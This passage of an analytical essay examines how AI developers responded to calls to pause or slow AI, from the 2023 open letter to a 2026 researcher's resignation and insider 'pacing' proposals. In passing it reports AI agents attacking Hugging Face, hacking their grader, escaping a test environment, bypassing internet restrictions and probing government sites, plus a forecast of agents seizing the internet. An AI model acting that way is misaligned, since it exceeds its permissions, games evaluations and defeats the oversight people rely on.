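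Both men also accepted restrictions in other cases. Ng approved of the containment rules that biologists adopted in 1975 for recombinant DNA research, because an infectious organism could escape from a laboratory, which he did not think an AI could do. LeCun wanted governments to regulate AI products as they regulate drugs and aircraft, and said a company should withdraw a product if a small trial showed real harm. People who simply resented control would probably have objected to those rules too.

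The letter also cannot have caused Ng's and LeCun's doubts. In 2015, Ng had compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, and in a 2019 article, LeCun had rejected the idea that machines would want to dominate people. Reactance could at most have made them express old opinions more forcefully.

LeCun seemed to see a larger threat than the letter contained. He objected to stopping research and development, and compared the proposal to the Ottoman Empire's suppression of the printing press. But the letter asked for a pause on only the largest models. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) repeated this two days after the letter became news. Russell also complained, in a video for the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*, that people had misread the letter as a ban on AI research. Someone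 who felt threatened might exaggerate the demand, but so might someone who had read only the headlines. LeCun went on to say that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research, so his position was closer to the letter's than he seemed to notice.

Ng's column is the best candidate for renewed commitment. He was "disappointed that we have let AI doomsayers get this far", and wrote that it was "time for us all to stand up for a realistic view" of AI. The column reads like a response to losing an argument in public. But he was urging people to speak up for AI, not to defy the letter by building larger models. He also favoured more safety research, auditing and public funding, all of which the institute's letter had requested. He rejected the part that would have restricted builders. The theory predicts resistance to that part, but builders also stood to lose from it.

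Richard Sutton and Ramón Brena both complained of manipulation, a word from the questionnaire, when they explained why they had refused to sign warnings that year. Their complaints are weak evidence of perceived threat, since both also doubted the claims themselves.

Sam Altman, whose company had the most to lose, was calmer. He said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. A month later he, Amodei and Hassabis, none of whom had signed the pause letter, signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Reactance theory would predict this difference, because the later statement described the danger but contained no demand that anyone stop. One would also expect it of executives who sincerely feared AI but did not want to give up their lead.

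### Air strikes, blockades and a prohibition

Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter either, because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for Time on 29 March 2023, the day the letter made the news, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wanted states to shut down the big computing clusters and track chip sales. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he thought they should be willing to destroy it by air strike, even at the risk of war.

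Yudkowsky was proposing that states enforce a treaty, not that individuals attack laboratories. Still, few demands could threaten builders' freedom more. Yet when LeCun attacked him on Twitter a few weeks later, LeCun complained about the effect on readers and did not mention being controlled. LeCun's worry that some readers might turn violent deserves an answer even from someone who agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger. Yudkowsky also had no power to order an air strike, and Rosenberg and colleagues report that people find powerless speakers less threatening.

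PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, holds public protests for a milder demand, an international treaty to pause the training of the most powerful general AI systems until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Stop AI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. WIRED reported that OpenAI locked down those offices in November 2025 after an alleged threat from someone who had been associated with the group. The lockdown was a sign that OpenAI feared violence, but it is weak evidence of what the staff thought of the group's demand.

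In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was both "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that people could build it safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, alongside public figures as different as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, and the institute later counted about 134,000 signatures. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign. Their absence is weak evidence of any particular motive, because executives may decline to sign out of anger, calculation or honest disagreement.

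A prohibition sounds more controlling than a six-month pause, but the reactance it provokes should depend on what the listener expects. People resist losing a freedom only if they think they have it. A researcher who believes superintelligence is fifty years away gives up little by agreeing not to build it, while an executive who hopes to build it within five years would lose his main goal. Reactance to the 2025 statement should therefore be strongest among builders who believe most firmly in the technology's power, including some who also fear it.

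Schumpe and Leander cite evidence that reactance is stronger just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards, when people can no longer do much about it. If so, anger at a proposed ban would be a poor guide to how builders would behave once a ban was in force.

### Whether radicals help moderates

Campaigners sometimes defend extreme demands and tactics by arguing that they make moderate ones look reasonable. A movement's extreme wing can help or hurt its moderates, and sociologists call this influence a radical flank effect.

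*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) provides the best experimental evidence. In two online experiments with 2,772 people, participants read about two groups in the animal rights or climate movement. The first was moderate and always described the same way, while the second was radical for only some participants. People supported the moderate group more when the other group was radical, because the moderate group seemed less radical by comparison and they identified with it more. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but a radical agenda did not.

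A field study had similar results. In *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British people before and after Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. The study had no comparison group that missed the news, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the experiments.

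By analogy, Stop AI's blockades could help PauseAI, but Yudkowsky's article would do less for the pause letter, because it was radical in its demand rather than its tactics. These studies also tested members of the public, whom the activists were not asking to give up their work. AI builders are in the position of an oil company's engineers and might react quite differently.

Reactance research offers two conflicting predictions for people in that position. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a "reactance decoy", in which people vent their resistance on one message and have less left for the next. They trace the idea to earlier research in which a message was more persuasive when it followed one from a less credible source. They also describe a "reactive spiral", in which a first threat leaves people angry and more sensitive to a second. Yudkowsky's article would have made builders more receptive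 to Hinton when he spoke out in May 2023 if it acted as a decoy, but less receptive if it started a spiral.

LeCun and Ng differed on this point in April. LeCun distinguished the signatories who feared sudden extinction from others he considered "much more reasonable", and he shared the latter group's worries about making AI systems controllable and factual. In his column, Ng called everyone who forecast a loss of control "doomsayers". LeCun drew the kind of contrast that helps moderates in the experiments, but he still opposed the pause.

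## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in 2026

Jacob Coxon wanted much the same as the pause campaigners. In his resignation thread, which NDTV quotes, he wrote that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". Unlike most of the campaigners, he had spent three years improving those capabilities. He was little known even among people who worry about AI, but his thread reached far more people than earlier resignation posts by more senior researchers.

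### What Coxon wrote

Coxon posted the thread on X on the evening of 8 September 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he predicted "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers chose their words to sound sensible in the press but expressed fear in private.

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* includes a Turkish translation of Coxon's explanation of why people at AI companies carry on. He wrote that many at OpenAI had not fully taken in the risks. People at Anthropic had, but they thought they must get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this an arrogant gamble that no private company should start. He asked researchers at AI companies whether they wanted to begin training a superintelligent system before anyone properly understood its mind, and urged them to use the moment to demand different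 conditions.

Research on group criticism and reactance suggests that AI builders would resent Coxon for publicly accusing his colleagues and telling them what to do. But he also made it fairly easy for them to agree, because he put much of the blame on the AI race and was hopeful that companies could coordinate.

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's story on the resignation, Coxon told the Journal that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and that he had found its efforts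 sincere. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but expected that the pressure to race would make companies cut corners. His warning therefore combined a forecast with a report of what his colleagues believed, and did not reveal an accident or a secret document.

### How colleagues replied

Evan Hubinger endorsed the warning 83 minutes after Coxon posted it, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a commentary hostile to the AI safety movement. Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 per cent as a personal opinion, not an official Anthropic one. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligent system and was "not clearly on track to". He said he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and not about present models.

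Zeteo, a news site, collected replies from seven other people in the industry. Anna Wang and Drake Thomas worked at Anthropic, Jason Wolfe and Marcus Williams at OpenAI, and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind. Alex Turner had left Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Irving had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Zeteo presented all seven as sharing Coxon's concern but asked what had taken them so long.

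Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher, but he had left for METR in late August, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile republished by Hindustan Times. Benton had also been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon. He was well placed to know what people at Anthropic thought, but his agreement does not show that Coxon had won over a stranger.

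None of these replies shows that Coxon changed a builder's mind. Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote as people who had long held the belief, though Coxon may have made it easier for them to state it in public. Agreement also explains their warmth better than group membership does, because his short stay at Anthropic and his public criticism of it should have deprived him of an insider's usual advantage.

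The replies are also weak evidence of how common the belief was. Zeteo selected people who agreed, and an employee who thought Coxon was wrong had little reason to contradict a former colleague in front of millions. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Nathan Lambert (2026) guesses that a "substantial group" of employees at the leading companies held similar views, but doubts that it was a majority. Lambert, a machine learning researcher, does not work at OpenAI or Anthropic, so he was relying on acquaintances too.

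### Why this resignation spread

Lichtenberg compares the reach of Coxon's post with that of earlier resignation posts by Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma. In the table, the figures for Leike and Sharma come from Lichtenberg, and the figure for Coxon comes from Amuse on X.

| | Jan Leike | Mrinank Sharma | Jacob Coxon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2024 | February 2026 | September 2026 |
| Work | Co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence | Safeguards research at Anthropic | Pretraining at OpenAI, then Anthropic |
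| Warning | Safety had taken second place to "shiny products" | "The world is in peril" | AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade |
| Views on X | 6.1 million | About 1 million in 48 hours | More than 123 million in 24 hours |

Sharma is the most useful comparison. He left Anthropic seven months before Coxon, and his job was closer to the subject of his warning. If being an insider were enough to make a warning spread, his should have spread much further than it did. But he was vaguer than Coxon, and Reporter.gr mentions a safety researcher, apparently Sharma, who left to pursue poetry. A reader could more easily take that for a personal crisis than Coxon's resignation, which named two companies and gave a deadline.

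Giving up his shares cannot explain the post's early spread either, because Axios did not report this until 9 September, when the post already had more than 115 million views. Daniel Kokotajlo had expected to lose most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI in 2024, and he drew a much smaller reaction. The sacrifice may have made Coxon more believable to people who were already paying attention. Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, but this gave him little motive to exaggerate, since an industry-wide slowdown would probably reduce its value.

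Public support from current colleagues is a better explanation. The computer scientist Cal Newport remembered earlier warnings from former AI company employees, and in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* he found the replies from people still at Anthropic more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger replied early enough to help the thread spread that night. His reply also removed the obvious objection that a disgruntled former employee had misrepresented his colleagues. When Leike resigned, Sam Altman thanked him and agreed that OpenAI had more to do on safety, which was much less alarming than an estimate of the chance of extinction.

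Lambert puts more weight on timing. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and argues that by September 2026 the ground had dried. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had announced a striking result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. More people outside the industry had begun to think they should care about AI. The attack came after Sharma's resignation and before Coxon's, so it could help explain the difference between them.

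But the attack was not enough on its own. In July 2026, after OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Lichtenberg notes that Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and that it drew a weaker political response than Coxon did. The signatories had far more standing than Coxon and could cite the same incident. However, their wording was much milder, and a joint letter gives reporters no single person to interview about why he quit.

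Lichtenberg also points to anger about data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Several polling organisations found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. By September, 64 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about higher electricity prices. Data centres were not yet a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. The anger could explain why people were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. It is weaker evidence that they believed AI could cause human extinction, because someone can oppose a data centre purely over an electricity bill.

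Chance and organised help probably mattered as well. Lichtenberg describes an "availability cascade", a process identified by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can amplify true or false claims, and it may start with something as minor as which accounts share a post first. According to Amuse on X, three professional advocates shared Coxon's thread within 15 minutes, and the Wall Street Journal had published its story 18 minutes before he posted. One of the three was Kokotajlo, whose interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan was circulating at the same time. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and thinks nobody involved knew how far the thread would spread. Advocates can't make every warning spread like this, or they would presumably have done it before.

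Timing and wording therefore seem more important than identity in explaining why Coxon reached more people than Sharma. Identity matters more in the comparison with Bostrom or Yudkowsky. Neither could report what employees were telling one another in private and have those employees confirm it. Hinton had also been an insider, but he had left Google more than three years earlier, and people already expected him to warn about AI. People had no such expectation of Coxon, and research on persuasion suggests that this made him harder to dismiss as repeating himself.

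Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development five days before Coxon resigned, according to Amuse on X. The morning after the resignation, Sanders cited Coxon in support of the bill. Mowshowitz reports that Casar had become concerned through a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, who are both outsiders. Their argument had therefore already persuaded Casar when Coxon's resignation gave him and Sanders an insider to quote.

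### The dispute over Coxon's past

Critics soon questioned whether Coxon was the ordinary engineer he appeared to be. One was Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and has long tried to build it. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, published on 15 September, Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon was "the real thing technically" and said he would probably hire him to train models if he weren't a "doomer". But he described Coxon as a long-time believer in AI catastrophe who had joined the industry and then chosen his moment to leave. Goertzel thought Coxon had followed the advice that 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation in the effective altruism movement, gives to young people who want to change AI companies from within.

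Goertzel accepted Coxon's expertise but attacked his trustworthiness. He cited Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London centre for people interested in technology and politics, which had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. He also repeated an unverified claim that Coxon had received a scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel took the claim from another organisation's reading of the foundation's filings, and he called the exact sum "online gossip" because records of individual recipients no longer seemed to be public. Even if Coxon did receive the scholarship, that would not show that he took a job in order to resign from it.

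The Wall Street Journal's profile supports part of Goertzel's account. Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, which helped shape his worldview. After university he joined a London community of "rationalists", people who prize careful reasoning and often worry about AI. He told the Journal that he was "definitely a doomer", if that means someone who thinks people will die unless they change course. He had encountered the argument for AI risk well before he trained a large model, so his work cannot have been the only source of his fear.

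Other parts of the profile fit Goertzel's account less well. Coxon entered OpenAI through a programme for people new to AI and specialised in pretraining, which makes models more capable. A friend argued that pretraining could be dangerous and tried to persuade him to leave it, but he stayed. Will DePue, a former colleague, described him as a "normal researcher" with typical concerns about the technology. Friends did not think he was especially likely to quit for ethical reasons. He says he had assumed governments would slow things down if they needed to.

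A secret campaigner might also have behaved like a normal researcher, so the profile can't rule out that Coxon had a plan. But a theory that fits both loud activism and years of quiet work is hard to test. Coxon might instead have read Bostrom's book as a student, found the danger plausible but distant, and become alarmed only when models began to improve faster than he expected. Bengio gave a similar account of his change of mind after reading Russell.

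David Sacks, who had earlier blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", suggested that Coxon might have joined Anthropic already planning to leave. Amuse on X largely sympathises with Sacks but concedes that the fellowship and the reported scholarship "fit either story". Sacks had a better point when he asked what Coxon had brought forward. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, Coxon answered, "No, not yet." Amuse on X concludes that the press treated a forecast as a disclosure.

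Coxon would probably accept much of that. Both supporters and critics have called him a whistleblower, but he rejects the label because he says he was repeating in public what researchers discuss in private, not revealing company secrets. Once Hubinger and Marks had confirmed that people at Anthropic feared extinction, readers could believe that claim without trusting Coxon. His forecast never depended entirely on his character, although readers who could not assess the technical case had little else to go on.

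A later report raised a more direct question about Coxon's honesty. According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the publication Pirate Wires found that a communications firm had been helping to arrange his interviews. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when the Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign. Pirate Wires cited two unnamed people and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September.

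If the report is accurate, his answer to Baier was misleading unless he understood the question narrowly. He had also told the Journal that he sought advice from members of the AI safety community, though only after deciding to leave. The email does not by itself show that the firm planned the resignation, because the interview was scheduled for the day after the thread, when any unknown person with over a hundred million views might want help with the press. Neither Coxon nor the firm immediately replied to Pirate Wires. Its report did not challenge what he had said about AI.

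### Respect for the man and doubt about the forecast

Jensen Huang of Nvidia responded differently from Goertzel and Sacks. He said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future, and he condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Huang has an obvious interest in continued AI development, and praising a critic's courage is easy. Still, he disagreed without alleging a plot, so his response gives little support to the view that AI executives had to discredit Coxon personally to reject his warning.

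Lambert also believes that Coxon acted "genuinely and with good intentions", and he criticises people who made him a scapegoat. But he thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, and worries more about AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons. His main objection concerns recursive self-improvement. He argues that automating some research would speed up progress by less than Hubinger and Coxon expect, because people still have to decide how to divide a company's resources, and models that excel at mathematics and software remain weak at intuition and creativity. This objection would apply equally to a forecast by Bostrom.

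Lambert also discounts the forecast because of its source. He writes that employees at the leading companies, particularly Anthropic, work with "a religious energy" and lose touch with how other people see AI. In his view, the inside knowledge that impressed many readers came with bias. He adds that many of these people had predicted AI's progress better than he had. His reaction suggests that being a company insider may help a messenger less with researchers elsewhere in the field than with the public.

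Emily Bender complained that insiders start with too much credibility. An essay in Prospect quotes her objection to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to the essay, journalists listen in wonder to people from the industry, whether they promise marvels or predict disaster, and put critics in a "sceptics box" or leave them out. Its example is the BBC presenter Victoria Derbyshire, who responded to Hinton's view of Hubinger's estimate with "Wow. Oh my god." Bender wants many different kinds of expertise to counter the power of technology companies.

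Bender's objection to Coxon's forecast is a good one. Training a model gives someone no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a dangerous one, and an estimate of the chance of extinction depends partly on that response. Her objection has less force against Coxon's report about his colleagues, because Bender, a linguist in Seattle, could not have observed what people at Anthropic said in private. Goertzel and Sacks attacked Coxon's associates and motives, but Bender questioned whether his job qualified him to predict the future, which would be in doubt even if he had no ties to effective altruists.

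### The months after the resignation

The attention spread to people who had been giving the same warning for years. Nate Soares said he used to struggle to interest members of Congress. At a meeting in Washington that autumn, which he had arranged with one representative, about six members came in to ask questions such as how much time they had. Mowshowitz attributes this to both the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. An insider's warning may have helped an outsider get a hearing, although lawmakers were also responding to their voters.

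Mowshowitz quotes figures from the political analyst David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. In the same data, 64 per cent of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Many other events were happening at the time, so the figures don't show how much of the rise was due to Coxon.

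More people left the industry. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was working on chips to make AI faster and cheaper, because he thought progress was already too quick. He praised his colleagues and said he had enjoyed the work. In his statement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, he did not credit Coxon with the decision. The research group Palisade published interviews about extinction with current and former employees, but most of them had already left their companies.

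Speaking out may have become riskier for those who stayed. In early November, a headline in 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) accused Anthropic, OpenAI and Google collectively of "dubious firings" and "fresh clauses gagging staff". An October headline said that OpenAI had dismissed three people working on how to monitor its models. 80,000 Hours campaigns on AI risk and encourages people to pressure these companies, so its descriptions are not neutral. But if the companies did tighten their rules after September, another employee would find it harder to give the kind of quick public support that Hubinger gave Coxon.

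## Calls to slow down from inside the AI companies in 2026

Coxon had already left Anthropic when he called for restraint. In the same few months, people who still worked at AI companies, including some who ran them, also asked for slower progress. Other AI builders received these requests more warmly than outsiders' demands to stop, but the insiders were asking for much less.

### What the insiders asked for

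On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* lists Amodei and two other Anthropic founders among the signatories. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing everyone together.

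The lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wanted tools for doing so "if it ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) puts it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz thinks careful wording won the letter many of its signatures. Its organisers asked for preparation instead of immediate action, wrote of "pacing" instead of a pause, and did not spell out the full danger.

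Signing the letter took less courage than resigning in public. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories were not breaking with their leaders, so the research on dissenters has little bearing here. Even so, 267 signatories (24 per cent) withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted as *Pacing the Frontier*.

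Most employees did not sign. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. He adds that well-known people signed at a much higher rate.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the signatories, went further on 6 September. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), he recalled a night in 2023 when he and a colleague realised that they would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in their lifetime, and wondered how to alert people. He now wanted mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

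Pachocki believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wrote that he expected and hoped for voluntary slowdowns until the companies had shared standards. Journalists disagreed about whether he had called for an industry slowdown. Constantin (2026) wrote in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that he had, whereas The Indian Express concluded in *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay* that he had stopped short of it.

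He did promise, as Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *An Alien Mind*, that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to judge when that is needed. On the same day, according to Constantin, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked.

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's thread, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies had to slow the pace at which they improved AI's capabilities, though they could go on training models. His plan had three steps:

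1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

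Anthropic committed only to letting evaluators in. Evaluators could confirm whether a company had slowed down, but giving them access does not by itself slow the company.

### How other leaders replied

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collected several executives' replies. The table also includes Zuckerberg's response, which ETV Bharat reported on 15 September, and Trump's, as Grech (2026) describes it in *Dario Is Right*.

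| Who | Reply to Amodei | Action he offered or cited |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed on the need to pace the frontier | OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators |
| Elon Musk, xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct but the details need work | His own proposal for an industry standards body |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Backed independent auditors | A code of conduct for Microsoft's own models |
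| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary | Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns |
| Donald Trump, US president | Rejected the idea as handing China an advantage | None |

There is little sign that Amodei converted any of his supporters. Altman had said in July that he had discussed the need to slow AI with White House officials, and he now said it had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023. Hassabis had published his proposal for a standards body in mid-July, before OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack became known. Altman, Musk and Nadella praised the proposal, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

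Amodei probably influenced Altman's promise to admit evaluators, which Altman made within hours and in nearly the same words. An outside campaigner could also have proposed evaluators, but could not have offered to admit them first. A company that fears falling behind its competitors has more reason to accept inspection when a leading competitor has already accepted it. Amodei had that advantage because he controlled a company, rather than because he was trusted as an expert or a colleague.

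The agreement of so many executives did not persuade Trump. Grech reports that Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech wrote that neither Altman nor Musk had defended the proposal since. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto writes that Altman did respond, at least indirectly, by saying that slowing AI could win Trump the Nobel Peace Prize.

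### From endorsement to changed conduct

The replies committed companies to very little. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed Amodei's whole plan. Altman wrote the next day that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before starting work on safety, but he did not offer to limit how fast OpenAI's models improved.

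OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited group of users, according to the Indian Express. The pause came after the Hugging Face attack and before either Pachocki or Amodei published his essay, which suggests that incidents had more to do with it than appeals to slow down.

A broader pause followed in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would stop training, evaluating and running its most capable models wherever they could use tools, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. Both reports attribute the pause to the models' actions. The warnings could still have helped, because OpenAI's leaders might have reacted less strongly if they had not already been discussing the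 danger.

Trump also shifted his position slightly. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and external auditors, the Associated Press reported. The accord resembles Amodei's first step more than his second, since an auditor can inspect a company without limiting how fast it develops AI.

### Why the speaker's effect is hard to isolate

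Axios observed in July that company founders and chief scientists were increasingly taking up a campaign once led by AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. The request had also changed, so the change in speakers does not show that builders accepted the warning once their own leaders gave it.

The 2023 letter asked companies to stop training their largest models, and the 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence. The July signatories asked for help preparing to slow down. Reactance theory predicts that people will resent this request less because it leaves them free to carry on for now. One signatory from OpenAI, who posts as viemccoy, said this was the first letter of its kind that seemed "meaningfully reasonable", because it asked the government for something the companies could not do alone. viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping", while another employee,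 Micah Carroll, thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both could sign because the letter did not commit them to either view.

Nate Soares, an outsider to the AI companies, would have written the letter very differently. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares called it decent "by the standards of 2024" but thought it played down the danger. The letter opened with the claim that AI could help create a dramatically better future, though this was not guaranteed. Soares compared this to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge is fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, and who begin their joint statement by saying it could improve people's commutes. If he had drafted the letter, far fewer employees would probably have signed it, and it would be hard to tell whether his name or his wording had put them off.

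Builders would also keep more control under the insiders' proposals. Under Amodei's plan, companies would keep training models and help set the limits, with evaluators and governments checking them. He wrote that society must have a say, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI argued when he signed the July letter that decisions about pace should go through democratic processes. But an executive would give up less by agreeing to Amodei's plan than by accepting the prohibition that outsiders called for in 2025.

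Amodei could also cite a new incident, while the 2023 signatories had nothing comparable. One of his two reasons for changing his mind was the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet using a lasting network of hijacked computers.

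His other reason was AI's growing capability. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much from the models of the time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that by 2026 models were informative enough for an extra year or two of alignment research to greatly reduce the danger.

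If Amodei is right, outsiders failed to win a pause in 2023 because they asked too early, and a more respected speaker should have failed too. Bengio and Russell signed that year's letter, and the companies did not stop. But the explanation is also convenient for Amodei, who had declined to sign. It overlooks that governments could have used the time to start developing tools for a coordinated slowdown, which Amodei and the other July signatories complained the world still lacked. That work could have begun in 2023 without a more capable model to study. IFP, a think tank, now recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which is partly diplomatic work.

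The speaker's effect is also hard to separate from that of the evidence, because the evidence influenced who spoke. Amodei says he called for a slowdown partly because of the Hugging Face attack. The attack therefore gave builders both a reason to worry and a more senior person warning them. In a comparison between 2023 and 2026, some of the attack's effect would be mistaken for his.

The bill that Sanders and Casar announced at the start of September avoids part of this problem, because it came only nine days before Amodei's essay, after the same attack and when AI was equally capable. But their bill would ban superintelligence, so builders who preferred Amodei's plan may have done so because it was milder. A fairer test would show AI company employees Amodei's three steps under Soares's name.

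### When insiders are harder to believe

Running an AI company gave Amodei inside knowledge, but it also gave critics reasons to distrust him. Chinese scholars had raised the question of motive in June, after Anthropic published a report on AI that improves itself. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before the report, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. A company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its product is extraordinarily powerful.

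Huang made a similar charge against AI companies in September, saying they stressed security problems because they planned to sell cybersecurity products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to The Indian Express. The theory could explain why a company talks about hacking, but it less easily explains why a company would let outside evaluators report on its failures, which might scare off the same customers.

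Other critics suspected that Amodei wanted regulation that would suit Anthropic. Aidan Gomez of Cohere complained that a few dominant companies wanted to bend competition rules and dictate terms to everyone else, and called them "a cartel by any other name". Gomez competes with them, but readers can check his complaint against Amodei's text. If the leading companies agreed on how fast to improve their products, they would restrict competition whatever their motive. Amodei recognised that parts of his second step were legally difficult.

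David Sacks argued that companies could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to build it, and that demanding regulation first would look like blackmail. The July signatories had a partial answer, which is that a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. That answer is weaker when several leading companies all say they want to slow down. Each could at least promise publicly to slow down if the others did, although competition law might limit what they could agree among themselves.

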